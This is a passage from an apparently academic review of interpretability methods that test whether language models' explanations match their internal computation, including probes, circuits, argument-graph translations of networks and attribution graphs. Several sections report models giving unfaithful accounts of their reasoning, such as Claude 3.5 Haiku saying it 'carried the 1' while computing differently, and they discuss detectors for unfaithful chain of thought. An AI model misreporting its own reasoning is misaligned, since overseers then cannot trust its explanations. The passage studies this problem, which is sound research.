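| None | 47 | 332 |
| One | 63 | 331 |
| Two | 71 | 336 |
| Three | 73 | 334 |

With three interventions, the success rate on the originally wrong questions rose from 13 to 20 per cent, while the rate on the originally correct ones barely changed. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that the graph structure matters to the model's behaviour. The stable results on the correct questions make it less likely that a random disturbance would have had the same effect, since it should also have spoiled some correct answers.

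However, the researchers calculated the change from the correct proof. The procedure selects only statements that belong to the proof and pushes them towards their correct positions, so a model that had gone wrong may have improved because it received part of the solution. The researchers acknowledge in the appendix that the graph isn't available for ordinary questions, although they don't raise this as an objection to the experiment.

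The reported comparison is with no steering. Steering by the same amount towards a graph with the same statements but shuffled edges would show whether the correct edges matter. If they do, the network can respond to information in the directions that the probes read, but this would not show whether it relies on that information without steering.

### Removing the structure instead

Removing information is a fairer test in this respect, because it can't give the model part of the solution. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, did this on a task where the prompt shows a small tree and the model must write the shortest path between two nodes. They trained probes for depth and distance on the hidden states of the nodes in the answer, then removed the six directions the probes used and ran the model again.

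In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, this lowered accuracy about as much as removing the six directions in which the hidden states of its written reasoning varied most. The distance probe also worked well on trees deeper than those it was trained on, but the depth probe's correlation on such trees was only 0.2 to 0.3.

The results were weaker on school arithmetic, where Dawes and colleagues had a language model draw the target graph from the tested model's own written steps. Those steps should be closer to how the model reached its answer than a solution from the dataset. The probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with distance and 0.49 with depth. Removing the distance directions lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for random directions. For an older chat model, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points. Dawes and colleagues accept that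 correlated information could explain such effects, and that how well a structure can be read may not match how much it matters.

### Circuits for small proofs

Other researchers trace a proof through the network's components. They aim to find a circuit, a small set of components that together do the task, and to show what each one contributes.

In an early attempt, Hou and colleagues trained GPT-2 on tasks such as finding the third smallest of sixteen numbers. Attention concentrated on the three smallest numbers in the lower layers and on the answer in the top layers. Removing the 10 per cent of attention heads most sensitive to the size of the numbers greatly reduced accuracy, while removing 40 per cent of the heads that tracked position had little effect. They concluded that the model followed the expected two-step tree. But any method of finding the third smallest number has to compare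 sizes, so these removals don't establish which method the model used.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, got much closer to a complete account by training a tiny network, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, for a single task. Given the shuffled edges of a tree with sixteen nodes, the network had to write the path from the root to a chosen leaf. It was right on 99.7 per cent of new trees.

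The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end. At each later layer, an attention head finds the edge that ends at the current node and copies the node it starts from. The network thus begins at the goal and moves up the tree one level per layer, for up to five levels. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. They expected this to make no difference if their account was right, and for paths of up to five edges the network performed almost as well as before. For longer paths, it combines sections computed at other token positions and resorts to a heuristic that favours nodes with children.

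The network writes a correct path from root to goal, but it finds that path by working from goal to root, so its answer would be a misleading explanation of how it found the path. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same task in single-layer networks that write out intermediate steps. These networks write the backward search first and then reverse it, so a reader can see both the search and the final path.

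Brinkmann and colleagues warn that large language models may not work this way. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, therefore studied models trained on ordinary text. A typical problem gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", says which of A, B and D are true, and asks about C. They found attention heads in Gemma-2-9B with four roles: locating the relevant rule, moving that rule's information to where the model will answer, finding the relevant fact, and choosing the first word of the proof.

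They then kept 13 of these heads working normally and gave all the others the values they would have had if the question had been about E. The 13 heads preserved 94 per cent of the model's preference for the right first word over the alternative. Removing any one of the four groups eliminated nearly all of this effect. This is strong evidence, but only about one word in one kind of problem. In the larger Gemma-2-27B, some of the fact-finding heads influenced the answer without going through the last group, so even closely related models don't have quite the same graph.

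Hong and colleagues also found that these models did little processing of the rules and facts until the question appeared, whereas a three-layer network trained only on this task began computing the answer earlier. This is another reason to doubt the method of appending statements to a puzzle, since adding "Fiona is smart" may trigger computation that the model would not otherwise have done.

Later studies have extended this work to longer proofs and newer models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) covers multi-step problems and more kinds of rules. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models as they wrote whole proofs in a fixed notation that names the premises and rule used in each step. The models were least certain when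 choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, or choosing a rule, so the researchers looked for the attention heads responsible for those choices.

They changed a fact or rule in the prompt so that a different choice became correct, and then restored individual heads to their original values. In Llama 3.1, restoring a single head raised the probability of the original rule by more than 30 percentage points. Switching off the most important heads for all three choices, about 3 per cent of the total, reduced the accuracy of the proof steps to nearly zero in every model. Switching off the same number of random heads reduced accuracy far less. Switching off the important heads also lowered performance on a general knowledge test more than switching off random heads did, so these heads are not used only for logic.

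Nguyen and colleagues' method connects written steps to the parts of the network that select them, which the probes for Fiona's proof could not do. It also partly avoids the problem of a borrowed graph, because the model learns which search order to follow from examples in the prompt. This setup makes the task artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that the same circuits may not operate when a model reasons in ordinary prose.

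## Can a neural network be rewritten exactly as an argument graph?

Brinkmann and colleagues had to work out their small network's method by experiment, but one simple kind of network can be read directly as an argument graph. In *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, Potyka (2020) showed that a multilayer perceptron is a QBAF if its parts are interpreted in the right way. A multilayer perceptron consists of artificial neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, and passes it to neurons in the next layer.

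### From neuron to argument

In Potyka's translation, each neuron becomes an argument, and the neuron's activation is the argument's final strength. A connection with a positive weight becomes a support, and one with a negative weight becomes an attack. Unlike the edges in the Kepler graph, these edges keep their weights. The neuron's bias, a number added to its weighted inputs, determines the argument's base score.

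Potyka concentrates on neurons that use the logistic function

φ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)),

which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A bias b becomes the base score β = φ(b), and a base score β turns back into the bias ln(β ÷ (1 − β)). If s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of an argument's supporters and attackers, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights of their edges, then

final strength = φ(ln(β ÷ (1 − β)) + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …).

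For example, a neuron with a bias of 0 becomes an argument with a base score of 0.5. Suppose it has a supporter of strength 0.9 with weight 2 and an attacker of strength 0.8 with weight −1. Their weighted strengths sum to 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, and φ(1.0) is about 0.73. This is both the argument's final strength and the neuron's activation, because the two calculations are the same. With a bias of −1, the base score would be about 0.27 and the final strength exactly 0.5.

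The input features become arguments with no supporters or attackers, so their base scores are the feature values, scaled to between 0 and 1. Evaluating the graph from the inputs to the output then repeats the network's calculation.

### What the exact translation guarantees

Potyka's graph has the same arguments and edges for every input, and only the base scores of the input arguments change, whereas the Kepler graph covers a single claim. If the bank used a multilayer perceptron, an auditor could enter an applicant with a job and no payslip into the graph and get exactly the network's decision. The graph would also correctly predict the effect of setting a hidden neuron to zero. Each argument corresponds to one neuron, so there is no flexible translation of the kind that let Sutter and colleagues match an algorithm to untrained networks.

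The match depends on using Potyka's rule for combining strengths, because a graph is faithful to a neuron only if its rule reproduces the neuron's actual activation. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) compares four rules on a small debate about AI and jobs. The main argument starts at 0.5 and has an attacker of strength 0.9 and supporters of 0.1 and 0.2. It ends at 0.19 under DF-QuAD, the rule in most ArgLLMs, and at 0.37 and 0.41 under two others. The paper gives 0.62 for Potyka's rule, but this must be an error, because the attack outweighs the support and the formula gives φ(0.3 − 0.9) = 0.35.

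Alfano and colleagues also object that, under Potyka's rule, no attack can weaken an argument whose base score is 1. This matters little for trained networks, since any finite bias gives a base score below 1.

ReLU neurons, which output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise, pose a more serious difficulty. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, give a conversion for these neurons, taken from earlier work. It turns a bias of −1 into a base score of 0, which the rule then treats as a bias of 0. If the neuron in the example used ReLU and had a bias of −1, its activation would be 0, but the argument's strength would be 1. Using the bias itself as the base score makes the graph exact again, but a base score of −1 can't be read as a degree of acceptance between 0 and 1.

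### Arguments that make no claim

Potyka wrote that the translation did "not seem immediately helpful" for machine learning, because the networks remain hard to understand "due to their size and density". The arguments are also abstract, meaning that only their relations to other arguments define them. The argument for the 41st neuron in the second layer, for example, has no sentence attached that a historian could dispute, such as "Kepler's works were once controversial". Gould and Toni (2026) likewise object in *Deep Arguing* that this reading doesn't translate hidden neurons into meaningful concepts. Kim and Lee add that a base score is supposed to be an argument's strength before anyone considers other arguments, and that a bias isn't a prior judgement of this sort.

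When neurons have no stated claims, readers learn less than they might expect from whether an edge is a support or an attack. Reversing the signs of the bias and incoming weights of the neuron with activation 0.73 changes its activation to 0.27, or 1 − 0.73. If a later neuron gave it a weight of 3, changing that weight to −3 and adding 3 to the later neuron's bias leaves the later activation unchanged. The new network gives the same output as the original for every input, but every support and attack at this neuron has switched. In an argument with words, the equivalent change would be replacing "the applicant can repay" with "the applicant can't repay", and a reader would see why the edges had switched.

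The guarantees about contesting a verdict don't hold for neural networks either. Freedman and colleagues could call an argument "pro" or "con" because it had a single path to the claim. In a network, an input usually reaches the output by many paths, some with an even number of attacks and some with an odd number. Raising the input can therefore raise the output for one applicant and lower it for another. Potyka proves that strengthening an attacker never strengthens the argument it attacks directly, but this result doesn't extend to effects along longer paths.

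The size of the exact graph is an obstacle even for small networks. One network in Kim and Lee's experiments has 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons and classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. Its graph has 2,000 hidden arguments and about 193,000 edges.

### Merging the neurons

*SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) makes the graph smaller by shrinking the network before translating it. The method runs a dataset through the network and records every hidden neuron's activations. It then uses k-means clustering to group neurons in the same layer that have similar activations. Each group becomes one neuron, with the average of the group's biases and incoming weights and the sum of the group's outgoing weights. Potyka's translation turns this smaller network into a graph that represents it exactly but represents the original network only approximately.

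Suppose two hidden neurons have activations of 0.7 and 0.8 for some applicant and support the output with weights of 1 and 3. Together they contribute 0.7 + 2.4 = 3.1. Merging them gives one neuron with an outgoing weight of 4. If its activation is 0.75, it contributes 3.0, which is a small error. But if the outgoing weights were 3 and −3, the merged weight would be zero and the edge would vanish. The graph would then show no influence, even though the network had a strong support and a strong attack that nearly cancelled.

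Two measures assess the result. Input-output unfaithfulness adds up the squared differences between the outputs of the original and the smaller network:

sum over examples and outputs of (original output − new output)².

Structural unfaithfulness does the same inside the network, comparing each hidden neuron with the merged neuron that replaced it:

sum over examples and neurons of (neuron's activation − merged neuron's activation)².

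In the example, the two hidden neurons add 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 to the structural measure whether their outgoing weights are 1 and 3 or 3 and −3. The measure compares activations, so a lost edge affects it only by changing the activations of later neurons.

SpArX also has a local version, which builds a separate graph for one input and gives more weight to examples close to it. In both versions, the measures have the same weakness as the bank's records, in which a job and a payslip always appear together. Suppose the bank's network has one hidden neuron that detects a job and another that detects a payslip, and only the first affects the decision. The two neurons always have the same activation in the records, so SpArX would merge them without worsening either measure. The merged neuron would respond to both facts, because it averages the two neurons' incoming weights, and the graph would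 wrongly show the payslip as a reason for the decision.

### How much survives as the graph shrinks?

Kim and Lee tested SpArX and their own variant of it on the tumour data, compressing the networks by 80 per cent. The variant merges one layer and recalculates the activations before merging the next, so that later layers can partly compensate for earlier errors. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, the variant brought the outputs much closer to the original network's, reducing input-output unfaithfulness from 0.0337 to 0.0137. It hardly improved the match inside the network, where structural unfaithfulness fell only from 0.8394 to 0.7825. With 500 neurons per layer, the two methods gave almost the same results. Even after this compression, a network with 20 layers of 100 neurons still has 400 hidden arguments and more than 8,000 edges.

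In 2025, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues asked whether shrinking the graph changes which parts of it look important (*On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*). They scored each argument by how sensitive the output was to its base score, and each edge by its average contribution over many smaller sets of edges. They then compared the small graph's scores with averages over the corresponding neurons or edges in the original. The table shows how many of the ten highest-scoring arguments and edges stayed in the top ten.

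| Dataset | Arguments, 20% sparser | Arguments, 80% sparser | Edges, 20% sparser | Edges, 80% sparser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower species) | 58% | 73% | 28% | 39% |
| Diabetes | 82% | 59% | 25% | 49% |
| Cancer | 78% | 60% | 27% | 28% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 88% | 60% | 31% | 62% |

The overall ranking of the arguments was more stable than the top ten. On the diabetes data, the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.995 when the graph was 10 per cent sparser, 0.968 at 80 per cent and 0.816 at 90 per cent. Peacock and colleagues conclude that making the graph sparser mostly preserves the scores for arguments but not those for edges. This is a problem for an argument graph, because its edges distinguish it from a list of important factors.

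The edge scores improve again as the graph shrinks, probably only because a smaller graph has fewer edges, so ten of them make up a larger share. The argument scores and edge scores in the table also come from different networks. Those for arguments had one or two hidden layers of 10 to 100 neurons each, while those for edges had at most 10 because the edge scores take so long to compute. Peacock and colleagues mention in a footnote that both kinds of score use graphs without edge weights. If the calculation ignores the weights, the scores describe a graph that no longer computes what the network does.

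### Editing the small graph

A reader who disagrees with a graph may want to change it and have the network change too. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) presents an algorithm that adjusts edge weights until an argument reaches a chosen strength. The algorithm succeeded on all of the several hundred graphs shaped like multilayer perceptrons, but these were randomly generated rather than trained.

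Peacock and colleagues ran this algorithm on the shrunken graphs and transferred the new weights to the original networks. The original networks' output reached the chosen strength in only 2 to 21 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and the amount of shrinking, but moved closer to it in at least 80 per cent. An edit to the small graph therefore usually moves the original network's output in the right direction, but the small graph usually fails to predict the new output correctly.

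Some of this failure may come from how they transferred the weights. They divided each new weight by the number of original edges it stood for, and they suspect that the mistake was giving each edge an equal share. Dividing at all also looks wrong for many edges. SpArX averages the incoming weights of merged neurons, so if an input supports a group of five neurons with a weight of 10, each of the five original edges should get 10. Dividing by five gives each edge 2, and merging the network again would not restore the edited graph. A corrected transfer might do considerably better.

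### Why transformers don't fit

Language models are transformers, which Potyka's translation doesn't cover. The main obstacle is attention. As *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) sets out, an attention head compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the tokens' values. Both the weights and the values they multiply depend on the input, whereas training fixes the weight of each edge in a multilayer perceptron.

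Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to two tokens with values of 0.9 and 0.1, so its output is 0.5. A graph with two supports of weight 0.5 would be exact for this input. If a change in the text moves the weights to 0.1 and 0.9, the output falls to 0.18, although neither value has changed. The graph would still give 0.5, so it lacks the advantage that the exact translation had over the Kepler graph.

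Normalization creates a similar problem. Transformers repeatedly rescale each token's vector according to the overall size or spread of its entries. A large increase in one entry therefore shrinks the others, so an argument can lose strength even when its own supporters and attackers don't change. The layers between attention steps are more like Potyka's networks, but many current models use gated versions of these layers, which also multiply activations together.

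A new rule for combining strengths could include these multiplications and make the graph exact again, but its edges might no longer behave like supports and attacks. In an attention head, giving one token more weight leaves less for the others, so strengthening one supporter can lower the result if it displaces a stronger one. No exact translation of a transformer into a QBAF appears to have been published. Kim and Lee leave normalization layers and skip connections, which carry a vector past a layer, to future work. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) covers various kinds of network, but its explanations are approximate and apply to single predictions. Tests with people found these explanations comprehensible and in line with human judgement, which is evidence that they are plausible but not that they are faithful.

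### Choosing readable arguments first

Gould and Toni build an image classifier from arguments that people can recognize, rather than translating neurons into arguments. Each labelled training picture serves as an argument for its own label. It can support pictures with the same label and attack pictures with a different one. A new picture attacks the training pictures that are irrelevant to it, which weakens their influence. Each label also has its own argument, and the system outputs the label whose argument ends up strongest under a ReLU version of Potyka's rule.

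A reader can see in the graph that a picture of a cat attacked a picture of a dog, and can recalculate the verdict. But an ordinary deep network supplies the base scores and edge weights, and it is trained to make the final label correct. The network could in principle classify the new picture by itself and then output weights that produce the right label, as the trained scorer in the 2026 ArgLLM might do. Gould and Toni try to limit such shortcuts by using the same learned comparison to decide which pictures are irrelevant and which attack or support each other. This makes it harder for the network to encode a verdict separately, but it doesn't explain why the cat's attack on the dog had the weight it did.

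## Do graphs of internal features agree with the reasons a model gives?

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) deal with a transformer's attention and normalization by drawing a separate graph for each prompt, called an attribution graph. They run a language model on the prompt, record its attention weights and normalization factors, and hold them fixed while they trace how information reaches the answer. If the model has also explained its answer, someone can turn the explanation into an argument graph and compare it with the attribution graph.

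### Building an attribution graph

A language model's neurons make poor graph nodes because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's neuron layers from a large set of features. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training penalizes both inaccurate outputs and feature activity, so few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

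The researchers build a replacement model by swapping the neuron layers for the transcoder. Its output differs somewhat from the original model's, so they add error terms for each prompt to make up the difference. With these terms and the fixed attention weights, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. The strength of an edge from a source to a target is

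A = a × w,

where a is the source's activation and w is the weight of the connection. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature becomes active if this total passes a threshold. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it adds 2 to that feature's input. Negative edges work like attacks. When a model completed a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, basketball features had positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". Error terms have no incoming edges, so anyone who traces an influence back to one has to stop there.

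The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A program estimates each node's influence on the answer along all paths, using the same formula that CAGE applies to sentences. It then removes the weakest nodes and edges, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so people read samples of text that activate each feature, label the features, and group those with similar roles. Simplified diagrams show only these groups.

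### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The obvious reason to answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas is that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. In an argument graph, these are two premises that together support the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku with a similar shape. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin".

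Experiments on the original model supported these edges. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named another state's capital. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. An argument graph would therefore be right to include Texas as an intermediate step.

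The argument graph would overstate how much the answer depends on the Texas step. Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the two-step reasoning. If someone removes Texas, "Austin" loses its support in the argument graph but would keep some in the network. The swap of Texas for California described earlier shows that the route through the state can determine the answer. But it doesn't reveal how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and swaps to places outside the United States sometimes needed stronger activation.

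The argument graph would also leave out the features for naming a capital, because they give no reason to believe that Austin is the capital of Texas. But these features help cause the answer, since the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital when the researchers suppressed them.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95 when asked to add 36 and 59. When asked how, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

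The attribution graph shows a different method, with two main routes. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The routes combine to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation where the model gave its explanation.

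| Claim about the calculation | Argument graph of the explanation | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 | yes | yes, as a memorized pair |
| The sum is near 92 | missing | yes |
| There is a 1 to carry | yes | no |
| The tens digit comes from 3 + 5 + 1 | yes | no |
| The tens digit depends on the sum of the last digits | yes | no, the two routes run in parallel |

Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by setting features to the opposite of their normal values. When they did this to the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. This alone doesn't refute the stated explanation, since 9 + 9 = 18 also leaves a 1 to carry. Disrupting the last-digit route also left the size route mostly intact, which is stronger evidence against it. Reversing the feature for the pair 6 and 9 spread the answers over a range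 of about five numbers, as expected if the model still had a good estimate of the size. However, reversing the feature for the final 9 produced 91, although by the same logic it should have produced 92.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. The steps in the explanation it gave are valid and lead to the right answer, so a reader who checked every one would find nothing wrong.

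An attribution graph covers only one prompt, but some of its nodes have the same role in other prompts. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Replacing it with a feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

### Reasons for a medical question

In another case, Lindsey and colleagues described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active although the word was not in the prompt. Suppressing them changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders the model had also represented, so the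 stated diagnosis did influence the answer. An argument graph that gave every detail of the case the same weight would still be inaccurate, because pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure.

The comparison was inconclusive in the case of a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, and one reason it gave was that this could be a sign of an acute, life-threatening heart condition. Features for that condition were active, but they received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the danger had affected the model's choice. The graph also explains only the word "chest", whereas the model gave reasons for the whole suggestion.

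### How good a standard are these graphs?

An attribution graph can show that an explanation is wrong only if the graph is accurate. Its error terms guarantee that it reproduces the model's output, so reproducing the output is not evidence of accuracy. Without the error terms, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts where the original model's prediction was wrong or had a probability of at least 80 per cent, so agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text.

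Interventions provide better evidence. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first feature. When the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each layer, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

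Holding attention fixed also means the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. A model completing the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group" seemed to make almost no use of the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word affected the attention weights instead. Their interventions could not detect such an effect because they also held attention fixed.

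Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases where it worked. The Dallas and addition cases therefore can't show how often a model's stated reasons match its internal ones.

People's choices in grouping the features matter too. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them by hand because no automatic method they tried was adequate. Other researchers could examine such choices after Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing these graphs for open models. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) compared a human grouping of a Dallas graph with an automatic one. The graph came from Gemma 2 2B and had 1,182 features above their cut-off. Their program tested the features on related sentences and grouped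 them by the words they responded to.

| Grouping | Features used | Groups | Influence passing through the groups | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 | 5 | 30% | 38 of 49 |
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 53% | 40 of 49 |

For each swap, Birardi and Paulo asked for the capital of one of the other 49 states, suppressed features for that state, and activated features from the Dallas graph. They tried several combinations of groups and a range of strengths, and counted the swap as a success if any attempt made the model answer "Austin". Swaps with randomly chosen features never succeeded. Nobody had annotated the other states' graphs, so in both rows the automatic method chose the features to suppress. Attention was free to change, so these successes are stronger evidence than the earlier interventions.

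Swaps based on the human diagram could thus control the answer almost as well as swaps based on the automatic one, although only 30 per cent of the influence from the question to the answer passed through the human diagram. A reader who sees five neat groups and a successful swap could easily overestimate how much of the computation the diagram covers. The automatic groups were also less effective on some other topics, and swapping them redirected the answer in 78 per cent of cases for characters in books but only 19 per cent for paintings.

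People also choose the labels in these graphs. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual way of interpreting the graphs "ad-hoc" and has language models write the labels instead. It scores each label by how well another model can use it to predict what activates a group and which outputs the group promotes. On a state-capitals task, human and automatic labels predicted what activates a group about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. For predicting outputs, the automatic labels scored 0.81 and the human ones 0.65. The system had an advantage because it wrote several labels and kept the best, but the result still suggests that a human label such as "say Austin" can be only a rough guide to what a group does.

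### More than one graph can fit

The two groupings in the table differ greatly in size but pass the swap test at almost the same rate, so the test can't show which is the right description. The graph also depends on the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and drew one graph with a cross-layer transcoder and another with a separate transcoder for each layer. The second graph had a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which was reduced to features in a single layer in the first graph.

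The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out an interaction shown in the longer graph, where Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two sets then reinforced each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the shorter graph is unfaithful to it.

Although several graphs can be drawn, the claim that Texas is an intermediate step is much better supported than any one path between particular features. Arora and colleagues report that researchers have found the two steps from city to state to capital in several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where the nodes were the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder's features. A stated explanation that omits Texas therefore conflicts with strong evidence, while one whose number of steps differs from a graph's may conflict only with that way of drawing the graph.

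### Looking for the stated reason in the hidden states

Reading one attribution graph takes an experienced researcher about two hours, according to a report cited by Birardi and Paulo, so comparing many explanations requires automation. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, have a model answer a question and then explain its answer. A second model extracts the concepts in the explanation, and the faithfulness score is

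F = (stated concepts that pass an internal test) ÷ (all stated concepts).

One example question is which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. The answer is Sweden, and the concept linking the film to the country is Ingmar Bergman. The internal test uses Patchscopes, a tool that describes in words what a hidden state represents. An explanation that names Bergman counts as faithful if he appears in the description of at least one of the selected hidden states. The last three columns of the table cover only questions the model answered correctly.

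| Model | Correct answers | Explanation names the correct link | Correct link found in hidden states | Explanation counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

All four models named the correct link in their explanations more often than Patchscopes found it in the hidden states. The models may sometimes have reached the answer by a shortcut and recalled the director only when they had to explain it. Patchscopes may also have missed the director in the hidden states. It could make the opposite error too, since it might mention Bergman while describing *Persona* even if the hidden state represents only the film.

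Finding a concept in a hidden state doesn't establish that the model used it, as with the proof graphs read by probes. Bhan and colleagues treat detection as a strong indication of importance in these two-step questions. For classification tasks, they use methods that estimate a concept's influence on the answer. In both cases the score ignores omissions, so an explanation of the answer "Austin" that mentioned Texas would score 1 even though it left out the direct route.

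### Measuring the distance between two graphs

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a whole chain of thought with the computation behind it. Its system, CIE-Scorer, builds an "internal" graph and an "external" graph, each with one node per sentence. For the internal graph, it selects a few informative tokens in each sentence, traces a small attribution graph from them, and compresses that graph into a vector. For the external graph, it averages the hidden states of each sentence's tokens at one layer and converts the average into a comparable vector.

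Both graphs get their edges from the same rule. If x_i and x_j are the vectors for sentence i and a later sentence j, the edge between them has the weight

(1 if j comes immediately after i, otherwise 0) + λ × max(0, cosine similarity of x_i and x_j),

which the system then rescales. To compare the graphs, it looks for the matching of their nodes that gives the smallest total cost. Differences between edges contribute α × (difference in weight)², and differences between nodes contribute (1 − α) × (distance between vectors)². The resulting distance is the unfaithfulness score.

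The external graph comes from hidden states, so it doesn't represent what the text says, and CIE-Scorer is comparing two internal representations of the same sentences. The edges in the internal graph depend only on the order of the sentences and the similarity of their vectors, so they don't show which sentence influenced which.

This design also makes omitted causes hard to catch. In the earlier chemistry example, a professor's opinion decided the answer, but the model never mentioned him. Neither graph would have a node for him, because each node stands for a written sentence. CIE-Scorer also traces influence only from the selected tokens within a sentence, so the professor's opinion in the prompt can't appear as a source, though it might still affect the vectors indirectly.

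Shen and colleagues trained the system on examples that people had labelled, so the distance is not a neutral measurement. Training reduces the distance for reasoning labelled faithful and increases it for reasoning labelled unfaithful until it passes a set margin. The table compares the trained system with a language model that judged the text using a detailed rubric. Llama 3.1 8B generated all the reasoning.

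| Dataset | CIE-Scorer accuracy | CIE-Scorer F1 | Judge accuracy | Judge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 69.0% | 60.8% | 52.9% | 59.4% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 78.0% | 71.5% | 61.1% | 67.3% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 77.0% | 72.8% | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| HLE-Bio (biology) | 78.0% | 79.7% | 70.2% | 69.2% |

CIE-Scorer had the highest accuracy and F1 on all four datasets, but it beat the best earlier method's F1 by only 1.4 to 4.2 points. The paper's reported results also contain errors. One table almost exactly swaps the main table's results for AQuA and HLE-Bio, and the text gives a 5.4-point accuracy gain on AQuA, while the main table shows 3.3.

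A more basic difficulty is that the labels come from FaithCoT-Bench, where expert annotators looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning that seemed to justify a predetermined answer. The annotators agreed well, but they could not inspect the models' internal computations. They would probably have accepted the explanation that described carrying the 1. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies here, since a detector that reproduces these labels has learned what unfaithful reasoning looks like to people.

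The system may have learned to detect text features that correlate with those labels, rather than a general mismatch between text and computation. Its mixed performance on new topics is consistent with this. A detector trained on biology questions did as well on logic questions as one trained on logic, but in most cases where detectors were trained on algebra and tested on another topic, or the reverse, they kept less than half of their F1 score.

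### Hidden states put into words

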